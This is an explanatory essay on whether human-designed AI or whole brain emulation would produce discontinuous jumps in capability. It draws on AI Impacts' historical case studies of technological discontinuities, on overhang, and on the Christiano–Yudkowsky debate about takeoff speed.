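# Sources of Discontinuous Progress Toward Superintelligence in AI and Brain Emulation

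## The question, the two routes, and what counts as a jump

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* covers several ways one might arise. Two of them would produce an intellect that runs entirely on computers, either by designing an artificial intelligence or by copying a human brain into software, which is known as whole brain emulation. Writers on the subject have often expected both routes to bring a sudden jump in capability rather than steady progress.

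In September 2014 the researcher Katja Grace, who was leading an online reading group on the book, found it odd that many people expected jumps on both routes. Technological progress, as she understood it, is almost always fairly smooth. Emulation looked to her like an exception, because its builders would in effect copy a finished design from nature instead of working one out. In *Discontinuous paths*, she compared this to an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. People's lock-picking tools get a little better each year, but they yield no nanotechnology until the lock opens, and then people have a great deal of it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that people design themselves, where many expect a jump for quite different reasons. Grace saw three possible explanations: some unifying reason produces jumps on both routes, the match is a coincidence, or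 she had overstated how smooth technological progress usually is.

Expecting jumps on both routes is puzzling only if jumps are rare. If one technology in fifty jumps, the chance of unconnected jumps on both routes is 1 in 2,500, but if half of all technologies jump, there is little to explain. (In the *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* thread where Grace first asked the question, one reader offered nuclear bombs and broken ciphers as exceptions to smooth progress.) Another possibility, which she did not list, is that one of the expectations is wrong. She later moved some way towards this view. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) announced a collection of reasons to expect a jump near artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, the forecasting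 project she co-founded, concluded that none of the arguments convincingly raised the chance above the low base rate for all technologies, though the project still called the question open.

### The two routes

Human-designed AI has three main inputs: algorithms, data and computation. Developers choose an architecture, which in current systems is almost always a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. They supply data, such as text or the outcomes of games. A training algorithm then compares the network's output with the desired output, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Developers specify this procedure rather than the skills it produces, so they often learn what a system can do only by testing it. The inputs can substitute for one another to some extent. For example, a better algorithm can reach the same performance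 with less computation.

Emulation starts from one particular brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, divided the work into scanning, translation and simulation.

Scanning means preserving the brain chemically, cutting it into pieces that a microscope can handle, and imaging all of it while keeping track of which cell continues where. Participants at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap broadly agreed on a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Translation turns the images into a runnable model. Software has to correct distortions, fill in lost data, trace each neuron through the stack of slices, find the synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another), identify cell types, and estimate how strongly each connection acts. Translation also requires a mathematical model of how such cells behave.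 Simulation requires hardware with enough memory to hold the model, enough processing power to run it at a useful speed, and enough bandwidth between processors, as well as a simulated body and surroundings for the brain to interact with.

Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly hypothesize that a brain can be emulated without understanding how it produces intelligence, which is what makes emulation "stealing" in Grace's sense. All it would take is a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This hypothesis depends on another, that below some level of detail the finer workings stop mattering. Most of the workshop's participants put that level somewhere between spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. A finer model needs more computation but less understanding of what each piece does. If there is no such cut-off,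 emulation is infeasible.

The more recent *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) regroups the requirements for emulation as recording brain function, mapping brain structure, and emulation and embodiment. It lists recording separately because a wiring diagram leaves many properties of the cells undetermined, and inferring function directly from structure remains unsolved. Copying a brain therefore does require learning some of its workings, if only at the scale of cells and synapses.

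The same researchers use an example to distinguish the two routes. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writing well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none, because it reproduces the internal causes of the behaviour as well as the behaviour. Many designs could fall in between, such as an AI that borrows a few principles from neuroscience, but these count as human-designed AI unless the copying is very close.

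### Measuring a jump

A dispute about jumps needs some way to size them, and the most developed one comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). A discontinuity is abrupt progress far above what extrapolation of the past trend would predict, and its size is the number of years by which the progress came early. Say a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. At the old rate those 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took 5:

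(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is 10 to 100 years and large if it is 100 years or more, so this one is just short of large. A discontinuity is robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point lies well outside any plausible continuation of it.

Because of the subtraction at the end, a technology that only catches up with its old trend does not count as having jumped, however quickly it catches up. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress in a day, the size of the discontinuity is zero.

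The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve used for the earlier trend. If the metric in the example had stood at 300 a hundred and fifty years before it reached 600, a straight line through those two points would rise by 2 units a year and give the 95 years above. An exponential through the same points doubles every 150 years, so going from 600 to 800 would take about 62 years and the discontinuity would shrink to 57. Real records can be far more sensitive to the choice of curve. For the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876, AI Impacts counted eleven moderate discontinuities against linear or exponential trends, and none against a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date. Under its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts assumes a line or an exponential unless the data very clearly show something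 else, and does not search for a better fit. This keeps researchers from explaining away every jump by choosing a curve to fit it, but it probably also leads them to count some jumps that a better curve would remove.

Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on what is measured. A new cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, might improve the cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injured workers, and it need not improve them equally. The first nuclear weapons were some seven thousand years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight but, on weaker evidence, were no clear advance in cost-effectiveness. Similarly, in Grace's example of locked nanotechnology, skill at picking locks stays on trend while the nanotechnology in human hands does not. Since anyone can build a metric with a jump in it, AI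 Impacts leaves out contrived ones, such as the weekly rate of seltzer deliveries from one particular shop to Grace's street around the time her household discovered that the shop was the cheapest.

In practice, AI Impacts does not test a point for a discontinuity unless at least two earlier points establish a trend, so first-ever entries are excluded. For example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which this method treats as infinitely many years of progress. Every metric that starts at zero has such a jump, so counting these jumps would not help measure how bumpy progress is once it is under way.

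This exclusion matters for emulation because the number of running human emulations, if it ever rises above zero, will do so in a single step that is trivial in the same way as the first scooter. AI Impacts replies that the first example of something important should also move a broader metric with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That seems right. For emulation, the natural broad metric is the mental work that machines can do at a given cost, and human-designed AI has been setting the trend on that metric. The same emulation would therefore be far above the trend if AI were weak when it arrived, but perhaps not above it at all if AI were very capable.

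### Jumps, fast progress and short times

People use "sudden" to mean a break in a trend, a high rate of progress, or a short stretch of calendar time, and these do not always occur together. A metric that rises by 2 units a year, gains 200 overnight, and then returns to 2 units a year has a break in its trend but a low rate before and after it. One that has doubled every six months for a decade has a high rate and no break. Calendar time depends on the distance to cover as well as the rate. At 2 units a year, a gap of one unit closes in six months, while at 100 units a year, a gap of 1,000 takes ten years. So a short interval between AI that matches an average researcher and AI that surpasses every researcher would not by itself show a jump, because the gap between those two levels might be small.

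Confusing fast progress with discontinuous progress does the most harm in discussions of self-improvement feedback, the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI Impacts notes that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the one before, although growth that sped up enough would look much like one to people living through it. The distinction matters because people can extrapolate a fast, smooth trend to estimate when it will reach a given level, even if that leaves little time to act, whereas the metric itself gives no such warning before a true discontinuity.

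Measuring jumps in years of earlier progress can make large jumps look small in fast-moving fields. If a metric doubles every six months, a fourfold jump overnight is worth only one year of progress. To reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, a single advance would have to multiply the metric by about a million. A study could therefore find "no discontinuity" in such a field despite a single step that most people would call enormous, so it is useful to consider a step's absolute size as well as its size in years.

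### Overhang

Some proposed jumps on both routes involve an overhang, which is a stock of one input that has outgrown what anyone can use until another input arrives. Take a factory that makes bicycles from one frame and one pair of wheels each. It can turn out 1,000 pairs of wheels a day but only 10 frames, and it manages to add one frame a day each year. Daily output is the smaller of the two numbers:

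output = min(frames, wheels) = min(10, 1,000) = 10

While the factory can make only 10 bicycle frames a day, better wheel machinery doesn't increase its output. If a new press then raises frame capacity to 1,000 a day, and the factory can already make enough wheels, output jumps from 10 bicycles a day to 1,000. That is 990 years of progress at the old rate of one more bicycle a day each year. If the factory could make only 12 pairs of wheels a day, the same press would raise output only to 12.

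The spare wheels determined the size of the jump but did not cause it. If frame capacity had risen gradually from 10 to 1,000, output would have risen with it, using up the overhang without any break in the trend. AI Impacts similarly argues that the ease of copying software may amplify an existing discontinuity but can hardly create one.

In AI the spare input is usually hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses the term for a situation in which enough computers to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone develops the software, so many systems could be running soon after the first. In the opposite case, the software is ready before the hardware is cheap, and the first powerful systems are expensive and stay rare for a while. *Computing Overhang* defines overhang more loosely, as any situation in which new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently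 than the old ones did. Its example is a production-planning benchmark that became about 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. This shows how much existing machines could have done with better programs, but it doesn't show a jump because the gain is a total over fifteen years.

In hindsight, chess had a large hardware overhang, but the programs still improved gradually. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994. Yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess software between 1984 and 2018.

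Whether an overhang turns into a jump therefore depends on which necessary component arrives last and whether it arrives all at once. For emulation, the last component could be hardware, scanning or translation. If it is hardware, the first emulations will be costly and few, and their number can grow as computers get cheaper. If it is scanning or translation, computing power may already have accumulated. The current state of the field suggests the second case. Zanichelli and colleagues report feasibility studies on large computing clusters that approach the scale of a human brain, though with much simplified neurons, while the largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution is about one cubic millimetre.

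## How often past technologies jumped

The most detailed evidence on how often large jumps occur in technological trends comes from AI Impacts, whose researchers collected historical cases between 2015 and 2019.

### Choosing and measuring the cases

The researchers searched specifically for jumps and did not try to take a representative sample of technologies. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and offered rewards for strong cases ($50 to $500 each, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). They received around ninety suggestions, then looked for metrics that each advance should have affected and that had historical data. AI Impacts explains that if someone told them fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, they might look up both the strength of hooks over time and how many fish one hook could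 catch. They never examined, or never finished examining, about fifty of the suggestions.

To judge how surprising a new record was, the researchers compared it with the rate of past progress. They chose the stretch of earlier history that seemed to follow a single line or exponential, and took the average rate between its first and last points. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might compare a 1992 record only with the climb since 1967. They concluded that a faster trend had begun after two leaps in a row, but not after one.

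Many of the jumps found this way are unremarkable. For example, estimates of book production before 1800 are noisy and come only every fifty or a hundred years, so a point will sometimes land a century ahead of the best-guess curve by chance. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump was robust.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. Of these, 39 exceeded a century, and 14 of those 39 were also robust. The 14 came from only ten events, because one event can move several metrics, and they fell in 12 of the 38 trends. The ten events, as listed by Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, were:

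| Year | Event | Metric | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing | 351 |
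| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of military delivery | about 500 |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Of the trends, 32% had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound on how often such jumps occur in similar technological trends, since people suggested most of these cases because they looked abrupt. The trends also overlap, with Djoser's pyramid accounting for three of the twelve, which use slightly different definitions of the tallest structure, and the *Great Eastern* accounting for two.

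But the researchers may have missed jumps, because they covered some trends for only part of their history. They also found many jumps where they weren't particularly looking, which is one reason Grace came to think large jumps were more common than she had believed, "though still not that common".

### Nuclear weapons

Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same work. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. The size of this jump does not depend much on the curve fitted to earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts it at more than three thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, whether the curve is a straight line or an exponential that leaves out early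 gunpowder.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, first looked for a physical cause for the jump. Nuclear fuels typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and even the poorest nuclear fuel holds far more than the best chemical one. But a better source of energy need not produce a jump. The first jet-propelled cars to beat piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, and jet-propelled cars then kept improving. Grace argued that nuclear bombs couldn't start with a weak version because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

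A reader objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. One made from reactor-grade plutonium would blow itself apart before releasing much energy, and the later American Davy Crockett weapon yielded the equivalent of only 10 tons of TNT. Someone replied that a small bomb can still release a great deal of energy per kilogram, and that the question is whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945. If it wasn't, nobody had a reason to build one first. The extreme scarcity of uranium and plutonium at the time makes this explanation plausible, but it means that economics as well as physics may have removed the intermediate steps.

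Physicists mostly came to think a nuclear bomb was plausible around 1939, when it was already worth building. The United States then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. Grace guesses that this spending brought the bomb forward without making the jump much larger. If people had known the physics for centuries and spent a little on it each year, they would still have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones.

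The first nuclear weapons brought no such jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that an extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development costs spread over the nine bombs built by then. TNT cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough, and it makes conventional bombs look cheaper than they were because it counts only their explosive filling. A similarly rough estimate for a planned modern arsenal is $400 a ton, so nuclear explosives eventually became cheap.

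Grace suggests that wartime haste might explain the high early cost. If a weapon is potentially very cost-effective, a country at war may want it sooner even if the extra expense cancels most of that advantage. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests more generally that people search hardest for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. Either explanation could apply to AI. A system might be far ahead of the trend in ability but initially cost as much as the human work it replaces.

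### Range thresholds in flight and missiles

Two of the ten jumps resulted from steady progress that the metric could not register until something else improved. From the start of powered flight in 1903, aeroplanes got faster and flew further. But no aeroplane could hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until it could fly the 1,600 miles or so across in one hop:

record speed = ship speed, while aircraft range is below 1,600 miles

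record speed = the higher of ship speed and aircraft speed, after that

The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, a speed the fastest liners did not average until 1909. With enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing speed therefore reflected sixteen years of gains in aircraft speed all at once.

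With ballistic missiles the connection between range and speed is tighter, because a missile is unpowered for most of its flight and so has to be thrown fast enough to reach its target. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, and launches at the most efficient angle of 45 degrees, the horizontal speed needed is

speed = √(g × distance / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing this comes to about 7,000 knots. For comparison, a Lockheed Constellation airliner averaged 288 knots on a crossing in 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* works out that the Soviet R-7 missile could have avoided a century's jump only by travelling at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

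Even so, the jump was not inevitable, and would not have happened if aircraft had improved as fast as rockets. Grace notes that someone watching rocket speeds climb could plausibly have forecast the jump, since the speed at which a rocket becomes intercontinental follows from the formula. The jump from nuclear weapons would have been much harder to forecast before 1939. For AI, the rocket case suggests measuring the separate abilities that a job requires as well as success at the whole job, because success may stay near zero while most of those abilities improve.

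It is unclear how common this mechanism is. Four of the ten events come from three closely related metrics of transatlantic speed, all of which have a built-in threshold because they require crossing an ocean.

### Superconductors and telegraph cables

A superconductor is a material that loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first known superconductor, mercury, was discovered in 1911 and had to be cooled to 4.2 kelvin, just above absolute zero. The record temperature then rose gradually. Physicists understood the standard theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it near that limit in a ceramic, a surprising kind of material for a superconductor. This jump equaled only 26 years of progress at the previous rate. A related ceramic made a much larger jump in 1987, superconducting above 90 kelvin. According to AI Impacts'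 *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020), the rate of progress rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year.

The scientific surprise thus came slightly before the large jump in performance, and both were part of a burst of faster progress. This seems common. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further rapid progress rather than a return to the old pace.

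A deep new insight about intelligence would be weak evidence of a coming jump in what AI can do. The jump from nuclear weapons did depend on new basic science, but Grace estimated from a list of scientific advances that about seventy in the twentieth century were on the same level as that science. The list included penicillin, for which AI Impacts found no jump.

The telegraph is closer to emulation in that an unfinished cable across the Atlantic carries no messages. Once the ship with the second cable reached port in 1866, people apparently began sending telegrams in less than a day. But the first cable, which failed within weeks of its completion in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The 2,085-year jump in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* is for a message of 140 characters. Similarly,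 a first emulation that ran very slowly could be a great advance for some purposes and useless for others.

### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* was a passenger steamship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. There was no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, which were about the same size as the biggest civilian ships just before the *Great Eastern*. The ship was 416 years ahead of an exponential trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

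The hyperbola that removes the jumps from warship tonnage has the form

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. The term c × year + d shrinks steadily and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. Someone who trusted this curve in 1858 would have expected ships of every size within 11 years, so no ship could have counted as more than 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* counts as 11 years early on this curve, and 13 years early on the corresponding curve for weight.

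The hyperbola shrinks the jump from about 400 years to little more than ten, but mainly because it predicts infinitely large ships in 1869, which leaves no room for a bigger jump. That forecast failed completely, and no ship exceeded the *Great Eastern* in length until 1899. A curve that fits two centuries of data and removes every jump from them can still predict the next decade badly.

Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the same ship only about 40 years ahead by length, though it counts the years until another ship overtook it instead of years of earlier progress. Sempere also found that the size of the jump in records for travelling round the world depends on how progress is measured. The first trip by plane, in 1931, was 11 years early if progress is measured in days saved, and about 40 years early if each halving of the time counts as equal progress.

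The *Great Eastern* seems to have been so large because Brunel wanted an enormous ship and was able to get one built. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, may be a similar case. It fired shells about 25 miles up, against a previous record of around one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone was willing to sacrifice accuracy and payload for it. These jumps reflect a change in what someone was willing to build more than a technical advance.

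### Advances that did not jump

Both AI trends that AI Impacts examined were smooth by its standard. In chess, Grace's most eye-catching point, in 2008, was only four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead, whether one measures the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. The AlexNet result is weak evidence, since the contest had just two earlier years of results to establish a trend.

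Fame was also a poor guide to whether other technologies caused a jump. Penicillin produced no jump in deaths from syphilis in the United States, partly because the previous drug already worked, although it was terrible to take. After the printing press, the clearer change was in the growth rate of book production, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.

Jumps were most common in features that are useful but not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and 11 of them had at least one equal to more than a century of progress. The six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job had only two discontinuities between them, neither of them large. This fits the idea that people smooth out progress on the things they compete over. Between 1841 and 1909, when liners competed for the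 Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest Atlantic crossing, AI Impacts found only one discontinuity, equal to ten years of progress. If the pattern holds, large jumps are less likely in any ability that AI developers are all trying to improve, but six trends are too few to be sure.

### From cases to a base rate

Sempere later tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for large and robust jumps. That gives 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

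The guess of a third has some support. The two projects had eight areas in common. Sempere rated seven of them as plausibly containing a big jump, and AI Impacts' measurements found large, robust jumps in three. But Sempere relied mostly on his own impressions, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. He also thought that requiring jumps to be "robust" excluded real ones with poor data, such as the fall in book prices after printing. Finally, his list mixes broad fields with narrow products, and a field as wide as robotics has many more chances to contain a jump than a single metric does.

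Sempere estimated that a technology that does jump has about a 1% chance of doing so each year, based on an average wait of 88 years, counted from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. Across all technologies, the chance is about 0.1% a year, which is also the average rate in AI Impacts' trends. At that rate, the chance of a jump over thirty years is only about 3%.

For some purposes, the share of progress that came from jumps is a better figure than the rate per year. In AI Impacts' trends, large robust jumps supplied about 14% of all progress, because the few that occurred were so large. The chance that a technology passes a particular level, such as human ability, in the middle of a jump is therefore closer to 14% than to 0.1%. The 14% figure also comes from a sample chosen for its jumps. Among trends with at least one large robust jump, such jumps supplied 38% of progress,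 so if only 8% of technologies have one, the share for technology in general would be about 3%. This correction is crude, but it gives an idea of how much the selection of cases could matter.

Later corrections have not changed the overall results. Since January 2023, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) has carried a note that it contains uncorrected errors, which probably do not affect its finding of no jumps. Grace expected many small mistakes in the data but said she would be surprised if the list of ten events gained or lost more than three.

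A more basic objection is that, with enough hindsight, a researcher can find some metric on which almost any advance was continuous. The advance would still have surprised people who were not watching that metric. This objection is strong in the nuclear case, since a smooth trend in costs would have been little help to a country facing the first atomic bomb. It is weaker against the overall count, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for metrics that might jump.

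### Applying the record to an unprecedented technology

Case studies can show that very large jumps happen, and they can test proposed causes. For example, the record of past insights is directly relevant to the argument that AI will jump because it depends on a fundamental insight. But the cases cannot determine which past technologies AI or emulation most resembles. Sempere raised his probability of a large robust jump in AI from about 10% to about 30%, partly because the language model GPT-3 looked to him like a possible discontinuity, and he said he had not made this adjustment in any principled way.

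The historical rates also come from a world in which people did all the research, and Sempere noted that his estimates might stop applying once that changes. Emulation poses a different problem, because none of the ten events involved copying a complete working design that its builders did not understand. The record can therefore supply a low starting probability for a jump, but it is little help in judging how much the peculiarities of emulation should raise it.

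## Arguments for hidden thresholds on each route

A low base rate of jumps matters less if AI or emulation has an unusual feature that makes a jump likely. Most proposed features are hidden thresholds, levels of some input or ability below which steady improvement has little visible effect and above which it has a large one. When Grace published her collection of such arguments for AI in February 2018, she found none of them very compelling. But she thought she was probably missing something, because many people who had considered the question gave a sudden, local leap in AI a substantial probability.

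### The rule that a worse version comes first

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the most general objection to hidden thresholds in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will usually build the worse version first.

Suppose a product has 50 components. If each contributes 2% of full performance, the last one raises performance from 98% to 100%. If the product does nothing until all 50 are in place, the last one raises it from zero to 100%. Most technologies seem closer to the first case, so anyone who expects a jump in AI has to explain why AI would resemble the second.

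Christiano infers that an AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. He calls this a slow takeoff, although AI would have large effects sooner than if weak systems were useless. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth averaging about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes about 23 years to double. The test can confirm a fast takeoff only after output has doubled within a year, which is too late to be a useful warning.

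Christiano accepts that his rule could have exceptions. He gave fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises a late 2021 exchange between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a jump.

The rule is also most convincing in crowded fields, where many people are looking for every small improvement. But it can be hard to say whether a field is crowded. Many people worked on flight before the Wright brothers, including balloons and airships, but few worked on powered aeroplanes. AI as a whole is now very crowded, but some approaches to it are not.

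### Humans and other apes

Little evolutionary time separates humans from chimpanzees, yet only humans have been to the Moon. In a late 2008 online debate about the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected more gradual change, Yudkowsky took this gap as a mild hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once someone adds the last gear. If AI has a similar threshold, systems just below it would look unimpressive, and a small improvement would then produce one that could do science.

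Christiano argues, however, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities behind human technology, which had little to do with the problems a chimpanzee faces. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology, or at sharing what they knew, could therefore have been available long before natural selection favoured them. Humans are also better at the tasks chimpanzees did evolve for, but by a much smaller margin. AI developers aim directly at useful abilities, so they should find the intermediate versions that evolution had no reason to produce. AI Impacts agrees, and adds that developers with this aim could probably make agents with chimp-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable than humans.

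Christiano accepts that the ape argument would be strong if evolution had selected mainly for technological ability. In that case, the difference between humans and other apes would suggest that three times as much computation and a little fine-tuning could radically increase an AI's power.

His reply assumes that developers will not overlook simple changes as evolution did. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of the reply, questions whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs, though it moves only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. In *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, a reader of that critique says such changes very probably existed, since humans did evolve, and agrees that the question is whether researchers would miss the equivalents in AI. They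 seem most likely to miss changes to an ability that nobody measures. For example, if a system is poor at organising its own work over several months, and no developer has trained for that, a small change could make it much better.

Another objection is that humans outdo apes mostly as groups. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk to each other. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) sets out this objection to his own view in some detail. If knowledge builds up only in a species that can pass it on, acquiring language may have brought an enormous one-time gain. A thousand beings who pass on 1% of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing, while raising that share from 1% to 99% might add much less.

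Yudkowsky replied that humans may be only slightly past this threshold. He argued that AIs could copy whole skills to one another, which humans can't. The printing press also seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which is odd if the main benefit came at the start. He was willing to believe that our ancestors crossed some thresholds, but was extremely sceptical that we have already crossed all the big ones.

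That seems reasonable, but it weakens the ape argument as evidence for a jump in current AI. A language model learns from a large share of what humans have written down, so it gets much of the benefit of culture early in its training. Crossing a later threshold would therefore not give it the part of the human advantage that came from accumulated knowledge.

AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes at particular mental abilities that evolution had plausibly been selecting for all along. It would also matter how much of human success comes from individual ability rather than from sharing innovations. In AI, the best confirmation would be a small change that produced a huge gain in an ability developers had been trying hard to improve.

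### The returns to brain size

According to one version of the ape argument, if humans differ from other apes mainly in having bigger brains, AI systems might improve disproportionately when developers give them more hardware. Brain size also correlates with intelligence among humans, and modest differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some skills, such as devising new theories in physics.

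Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms, rather than larger brains, account for most of the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time.

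He finds some evidence about returns to size in how brains and their algorithms evolved together. A human brain uses around 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If further thinking were worth little, natural selection would tend to shrink the brain and spend the saved energy elsewhere, for instance on the immune system. Brains grew instead, which suggests that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable.

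A simple model makes this more precise. Let the amount of thinking be a × b, where a is the efficiency of the algorithms and b is the size of the brain, and let each unit of size cost c. Natural selection favours the size that maximises

benefit(a × b) − c × b

If the benefit is the logarithm of the amount of thinking, the best brain size is 1/c, which more efficient algorithms don't change. If the benefit is the square root of the amount of thinking, the best size is a / (4c²), which grows as the algorithms improve. So if better algorithms did cause human brains to grow, the returns to thinking diminished more slowly than a logarithm. But richer food could have lowered c, and tougher social competition could have raised the benefit of thinking. Either would have enlarged the brain even if the returns were logarithmic.

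Yudkowsky draws mainly qualitative lessons. The path to human intelligence did not need exponentially more hardware for each step, contrary to one common argument against superintelligence. But a brain 25% larger than average doesn't guarantee superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. The correlation between brain size and measured IQ is about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or illness could account for some of it.

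Even very steep returns to size would not produce a jump by themselves. AI Impacts points out that if extra hardware were a cheap way to get large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. If ten times the hardware makes a system a hundred times as useful, a developer who doubles its hardware every six months will see very fast progress, but no jump. A jump requires a sudden opportunity to use more hardware, such as a new algorithm arriving when many computers are already available.

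Better measurements of how brain size relates to particular skills would help settle how steep the returns are. For AI, the most direct evidence for a threshold would be an important ability that barely changes over several tenfold increases in computation and then rises sharply over the next one.

### A single algorithm still to be found

If intelligence depends on one simple idea, people may discover it in very few steps, and at least one of those steps could be huge. AI Impacts lists a few reasons to suspect that intelligence is this simple. Evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly. Some people also think that the mental operations needed to play the board game Go may be nearly all that a wide range of intellectual work requires, given a way to handle more contexts. Or deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, might already be the right algorithm. In that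 case, people have already found the main insight, and what remains is to add hardware and make adjustments, which would normally bring gradual progress.

However, simplicity is not enough to cause a jump. People have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is an unusually simple innovation, and if very simple innovations caused jumps more often than its searches had found.

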